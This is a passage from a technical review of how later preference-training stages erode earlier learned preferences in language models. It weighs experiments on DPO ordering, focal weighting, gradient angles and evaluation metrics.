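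For adapters, all these amounts are small next to the model itself, so access to old data is likely to matter more than disk space. O-LoRA and ELLA avoid the privacy problem that GEM and A-GEM share with replay. LifeAlign's consolidation could avoid it too, but Li and colleagues tested the consolidation together with replay, so their results don't show how well it would work alone.

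## Which earlier preferences are lost, and whether weighting explains it

Every method above assumes that later training erodes earlier preferences. Bhandari and colleagues tested this assumption in eight two-stage runs, one of which was the experiment that trained Llama for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. They took two objectives from each of four datasets and trained the same model on them in both orders, using ordinary DPO and re-anchoring at stage 2. The objectives were:

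- helpfulness and harmlessness, from Anthropic's data
- verbosity and coherence, from HelpSteer2, which rates each response separately for each quality (about 2,000 training pairs per objective)
- helpfulness and harmlessness, from PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer
- instruction following and honesty, from UltraFeedback, two qualities that good answers tend to share

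The table follows the objective trained first. Accuracy is again the share of pairs with a positive margin against the original model.

| Data and order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 (%) | Accuracy after stage 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| Anthropic: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
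| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4 | 84.1 |

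The average margin on the earlier preference fell in four of the eight runs and rose in the other four. Harmlessness training on Anthropic's data reduced the helpfulness margin by 69%, while on UltraFeedback the honesty margin more than doubled during training on instruction following. All the runs used the same loss, and the second stage of each began with all pairs at the same gradient weight. Equal weighting is therefore not enough to cause forgetting, though it could still make forgetting worse when the two datasets conflict.

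These comparisons are limited because Bhandari and colleagues used one model, one random seed and adapters throughout, and the amount of training varied from fewer than 70 steps per stage on HelpSteer2 to 875 on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback result is also less surprising because training on instruction following alone gave an honesty margin of 7.471, higher than the 5.331 from training on honesty itself, so stage 2 was close to more training on the same preference. The researchers report prompt overlap only for Anthropic's data, so the two UltraFeedback sets may share prompts.

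### What the later data do to an untrained model

Bhandari and colleagues tested both objectives after stage 1, including the one they had not yet trained. This lets us compare a dataset's effect on an objective the model has just learned with its effect on the same objective in the original model.

| Later dataset and the objective it affects | Change in margin, starting from the original model | Change in margin, as stage 2 |
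|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness, on harmlessness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Anthropic harmlessness, on helpfulness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence, on verbosity | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity, on coherence | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| PKU helpfulness, on harmlessness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| PKU harmlessness, on helpfulness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| UltraFeedback honesty, on instructions | +6.152 | +6.919 |
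| UltraFeedback instructions, on honesty | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The effect has the same direction in every row. Anthropic's harmlessness data lowered the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether or not the model had just been trained on helpfulness. This does not fit well with the view that forgetting consists of overwriting well-learned judgments, because most of the loss also occurs without earlier helpfulness training. Coherence is the exception, since verbosity training hardly affected its margin in the original model but removed about a fifth of it after coherence training.

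The average margin can also rise while many pairs get worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on the PKU data, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by ten points. If the margins followed a bell curve, these figures imply that their standard deviation grew from about 1.4 to 6.6. Some pairs gained a great deal, and many others dropped below zero. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage in this case. For the same training order on Anthropic's data, the same calculation gives a nearly constant standard deviation, which suggests that the whole distribution moved down.

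### Gains and losses question by question

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) looks for hidden changes of this kind in factual knowledge. It uses 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to compare almost 30 models with the versions from which their further training started. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards. A change from wrong to right counts as backward transfer, a term this report has so far used for an average. A model that loses 15 answers out of 100 and gains 15 others has the same accuracy as before, even though knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another.

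Lucky guesses complicate the count, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the changes that guessing alone would produce. With accuracy a before training, accuracy b after it and k possible answers, the estimate for forgetting is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by luck, and the second is its error rate afterwards. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with four options, the formula gives 2%, which would reduce a raw forgetting rate of 10% to 8%. (The paper's own example says about 6%.)

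This correction is probably too small. A model that guessed on a question before training will often have to guess on it again afterward, and a guess is wrong three times in four, far more often than the model's answer to an average question. If accuracy stays at 80% and the model's knowledge doesn't change, guessing would turn 5% of the answers from right to wrong, but the formula removes only 1.3%. Real forgetting may therefore be lower than the reported figures.

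Even so, those figures were mostly low to moderate. After instruction tuning and training on worked reasoning, models lost some knowledge of culture and general facts, and made larger gains in mathematics and logic when training began from a base model. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained narrowly on programming problems forgot consistently more, but part of this loss came from not following the answer format. Some gave a number instead of a letter, or put the answer inside computer code.

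Other experiments found much larger losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 points. Harmon and colleagues attribute such contrasts to a gap between research on continual learning and the training pipelines that developers actually use. Their results concern knowledge rather than preferences but, like the Llama runs, show that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on what the later training contains.

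### Whether confident pairs lose most

Li and colleagues' explanation implies that well-learned pairs are at particular risk. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the test pairs for the earlier objective into quarters by the model's margin after stage 1, then measured how each quarter changed during stage 2, counting negative changes as losses. The margin is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model.

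| Data and order | Least confident quarter | Second | Third | Most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmless, then helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| Anthropic: helpful, then harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
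| PKU: harmless, then helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU: helpful, then harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

The most confident quarter of pairs changed more than any other quarter in six of the eight runs, but it gained in five of those six. It lost the most in only two runs, clearly when harmlessness followed helpfulness on Anthropic's data and slightly when verbosity followed coherence. High confidence therefore does not generally make a pair especially vulnerable.

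Regression to the mean could account for part of the losses in those two runs. A pair's margin after stage 1 depends partly on chance, such as the order of the batches. Sorting by that margin puts pairs that benefited from chance in the top quarter, and their margins will tend to fall if later training removes those chance effects. If chance accounted for half of the variance in margins, the top quarter would start about 1.27 standard deviations above the average and fall by 0.64, even if later training did no special harm to confident pairs.

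The coherence run fits this pattern, since the bottom quarter rose, the top quarter fell and the overall average barely moved. In the Anthropic run, the effect could have combined with a general decline. It can't explain the UltraFeedback runs, where the top quarter pulled further ahead. If it also operated there, the true gains were larger than the measured ones. Sorting the pairs by their margins from another stage 1 run with a different seed would remove much of the effect, but Bhandari and colleagues used only one seed.

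These results are only indirect evidence about focal weighting. The quarters are based on the model's own ranking, not on its DPO confidence, which is still 0.5 for a top-quarter pair if training never changed how the model scores it. The runs also used no replay, so no weighting rule could have acted on the old pairs.

If the two kinds of confidence roughly agree, a replay rule that gives less weight to confident pairs would do little harm on data like UltraFeedback, where later training strengthens those pairs anyway. It would suit the Anthropic run poorly, because the pairs that lost most would have started with the least corrective weight. However, a model can lose some of a large margin and still rank the responses correctly, so developers who care only about the ranking might reasonably put the weight on pairs with margins closer to zero.

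### What the gradient angles can show

The obvious explanation for lost margins is that training on the new data moves the parameters in a direction that harms the old objective. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by pausing at intervals during stage 2 and comparing the gradient of the old objective's loss on a fixed batch with the gradient of the current training batch. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles and +1 when they point in the same direction.

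The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of forgetting. They suggest indirect causes, such as drift, an imbalance in the strength of the two signals, or the lack of further exposure to the old data. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only adapter parameters and one reference batch. Each average also comes from only five to eight measurements.

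The cosine of −0.007 could reflect a weak but real opposition between the gradients or none at all, depending on how many directions they effectively occupy. Two random directions among the 84 million adapter parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, less than a sixtieth of the observed value. But real gradients concentrate in far fewer directions, and with 20,000 effective directions, chance alone would typically produce a cosine of about 0.007 in magnitude.

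Small effects also accumulate over hundreds of steps, but so do the gains on the new objective, so accumulation alone doesn't establish that small effects explain the loss. By the interference formula, if the two gradients have equal lengths, a cosine of −0.007 lowers the old margin by 0.007 for each unit that the new one gains. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on Anthropic's data, the old margin actually fell by 0.52 per unit.

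Noise could explain this gap. Much of a batch's gradient is specific to the few pairs in that batch and has little effect on the average margin of other pairs, old or new. This part makes the gradient longer, which pulls every cosine towards zero. The cosine between two different batches from the new dataset would therefore be a fairer baseline. If it were only about 0.013, a cosine of −0.007 with the old objective would be enough to explain the observed loss. In the opposite order, the loss was 0.28 and the cosine was −0.004, so the baseline would need to be about 0.015. Bhandari and colleagues don't report this baseline, so the calculation shows only that weak opposition could be enough.

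The UltraFeedback runs give a stronger reason for caution. Stage 2 raised the earlier objective's margin by about 7 in both orders, so the two objectives clearly helped each other, yet the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001. If the cosine can be near zero when the objectives agree this strongly, it could also be near zero when they conflict substantially.

An average over the whole network can also hide local conflict. If half of the parameters have a cosine of −0.5 and the other half +0.5, with gradients of equal length, the overall cosine is zero. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore measures the angle separately for each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found opposition at the finer scale of individual neurons. Neurons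 that promoted helpfulness often suppressed harmlessness, or the reverse, and many neurons served both objectives. They studied models that score responses, so the finding may not carry over to models that write them.

Bhandari and colleagues also compare the stage 1 adapter with the movement during stage 2. The cosines were again near zero, and they infer that later training moves at right angles to the earlier change instead of reversing it, but the comparison was almost entirely with random starting values. An adapter normally starts with one of its two matrices filled with random numbers. For an adapter of this size, the usual starting values give a total length of about 48.9, and the measured lengths after stage 1 were between 48.8 and 49.4. Even a stage 2 update that exactly undid a stage 1 update of the same size would have been within ten degrees of a right angle to the stage 1 adapter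 in every run.

Other papers have found both clear opposition and clear agreement. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that when a quarter of the new training data was harmful, the cosine between the new task's gradient and the safety gradient stayed negative throughout. Removing the conflicting part of the task gradient preserved the model's safety. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found moderately positive cosines between the overall parameter changes for helpfulness and harmlessness, and only mild trade-offs. Overall changes average over many batches, so noise shrinks their cosines less than it shrinks cosines between single-batch gradients.

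Direct opposition is therefore a reasonable explanation when new data contradict old judgments. Anthropic's two datasets contain no reversed labels, and the measurements for them rule out strong opposition between individual batches. However, these measurements can't distinguish drift from a weak, steady push in the wrong direction.

### Better-chosen examples or smaller steps

Focal weighting reduced forgetting in both the LifeAlign and *φ-DPO* experiments. This may be because it gives more weight to the right examples, or simply because it moves the model less. At a margin of zero, it reduces a pair's gradient weight to 60% of DPO's, and the reduction grows as the model learns. A lower learning rate would also move the model less, but without changing the relative weight of examples.

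The reduction is largest in batches with many mastered pairs. In the earlier batch of 100 pairs at confidence 0.9 and ten at 0.5, the total focal weight is 22% of the total DPO weight. A suitable control would multiply every DPO weight in that batch by 0.22. The total weight would then match that of the focal loss, but the mastered pairs would account for two-thirds of it, compared with 9% under the focal loss. Any remaining difference in forgetting would come from how the weight is distributed among the pairs.

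Neither Li and colleagues nor *φ-DPO* reports a control of this kind in the main experiments or ablations. Neither paper compares the losses at a lower learning rate, or at points where the models had moved equally far from the start of the stage. Each paper trains all its versions at the same rates.

Adaptive optimizers weaken the smaller-step explanation but don't eliminate it. They largely cancel a constant reduction in the gradient, such as the one at the start of a re-anchored stage. But focal weights fall faster as the model learns than the optimizer's running averages can adjust, so the steps under the focal loss get smaller late in a stage, which in effect stops training earlier.

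The strongest evidence that the focal loss weights examples well is that the models in both experiments learned no less under it. By contrast, simply restraining the model more in *φ-DPO*, by raising β from 0.05 to 0.10, cut forgetting from 1.66 points to 0.37 but lowered accuracy at the end of each task's training stage by a point.

Methods that learn the new task equally well may still differ in step size, though, because a lower learning rate sometimes doesn't reduce new-task performance. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which smaller learning rates reduced the loss of general ability while new-task performance stayed about the same. It argues that researchers should compare methods only after tuning each one for both learning and retention, a standard that the LifeAlign comparison doesn't meet. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive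 Learning Rates*, lower rates also reduced forgetting but left the new task poorly learned. Both papers concern supervised training, and the difference in results probably depends on whether the original rate was higher than the task needed.

In *φ-DPO*, the model trained with γ = 5 forgot almost as much as with DPO, although the preference loss had far less weight. This doesn't rule out the smaller-step explanation, because a high γ also leaves more of the update to supervised training, which had caused much more forgetting when used alone. The best value of γ may therefore be the one that balances the two losses, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of a better choice of pairs.

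Supervised methods provide some support for choosing examples. *InfoSFT* attributes its better balance of learning and forgetting to giving the most weight to tokens of middling confidence, and argues that a rule proportional to the model's probability does not achieve that balance. Focal weighting for preferences still needs its own test. A simple one would compute the focal weights for a batch and then shuffle them among its pairs, so that the same weights no longer depend on confidence. If the shuffled weights reduced forgetting just as much, the benefit would not come from weighting by confidence.

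### What the scores measure

Part of the disagreement about forgetting comes from the scores themselves.

| Work | Score | Who writes the answer | Main weakness for measuring preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Word overlap with a reference answer | The model | Penalizes good answers in different words |
| Li and colleagues | Grade from another language model | The model | Depends on the judge and its instructions |
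| *φ-DPO* | Accuracy on tasks with known answers | The model | Tests skill and knowledge |
| Harmon and colleagues | Changes in individual multiple-choice answers | The model | Tests knowledge, and guessing adds noise |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Margins on fixed preference pairs | People or other models | May not predict what the model would write |

In the LifeAlign results, the amount of forgetting measured in the same model can depend heavily on the score used. With replay and neither of LifeAlign's components, backward transfer was −7.67 on BLEU-4 and −7.02 on the judge's grades, but only −0.24 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, as BLEU-4 does. The focal loss therefore had almost no forgetting to repair on ROUGE-L, where it improved backward transfer by 0.91. CPPO, trained on Mistral, had a backward transfer of −9.86 on BLEU-4 but +0.04 on the judge's grades.

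Word overlap is an especially doubtful measure of harmlessness, since a model can word a refusal in many ways. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the model trained on all six tasks together scored lower than replay on BLEU-4 (5.28 against 12.99), but the judge graded it higher (50.19 against 47.88).

Margins come closest to what DPO trains, but long responses can have a large influence on the DPO margin. Bhandari and colleagues' per-token margin removes much of that influence, so the two measures can lead to different conclusions about whether the model forgot anything. This matters most for verbosity, where the preferred response is usually the longer one. After coherence training, the average DPO margin for verbosity had fallen by 0.273, yet the per-token margin had risen on 61% of the pairs.

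The evidence on weighting and the evidence on margins come from separate experiments. Li and colleagues tested focal weighting on preference data but scored the model's written answers, while Bhandari and colleagues tracked individual preference pairs but trained only with ordinary DPO. Neither experiment shows whether focal weighting preserves the margins of the pairs it is meant to protect.
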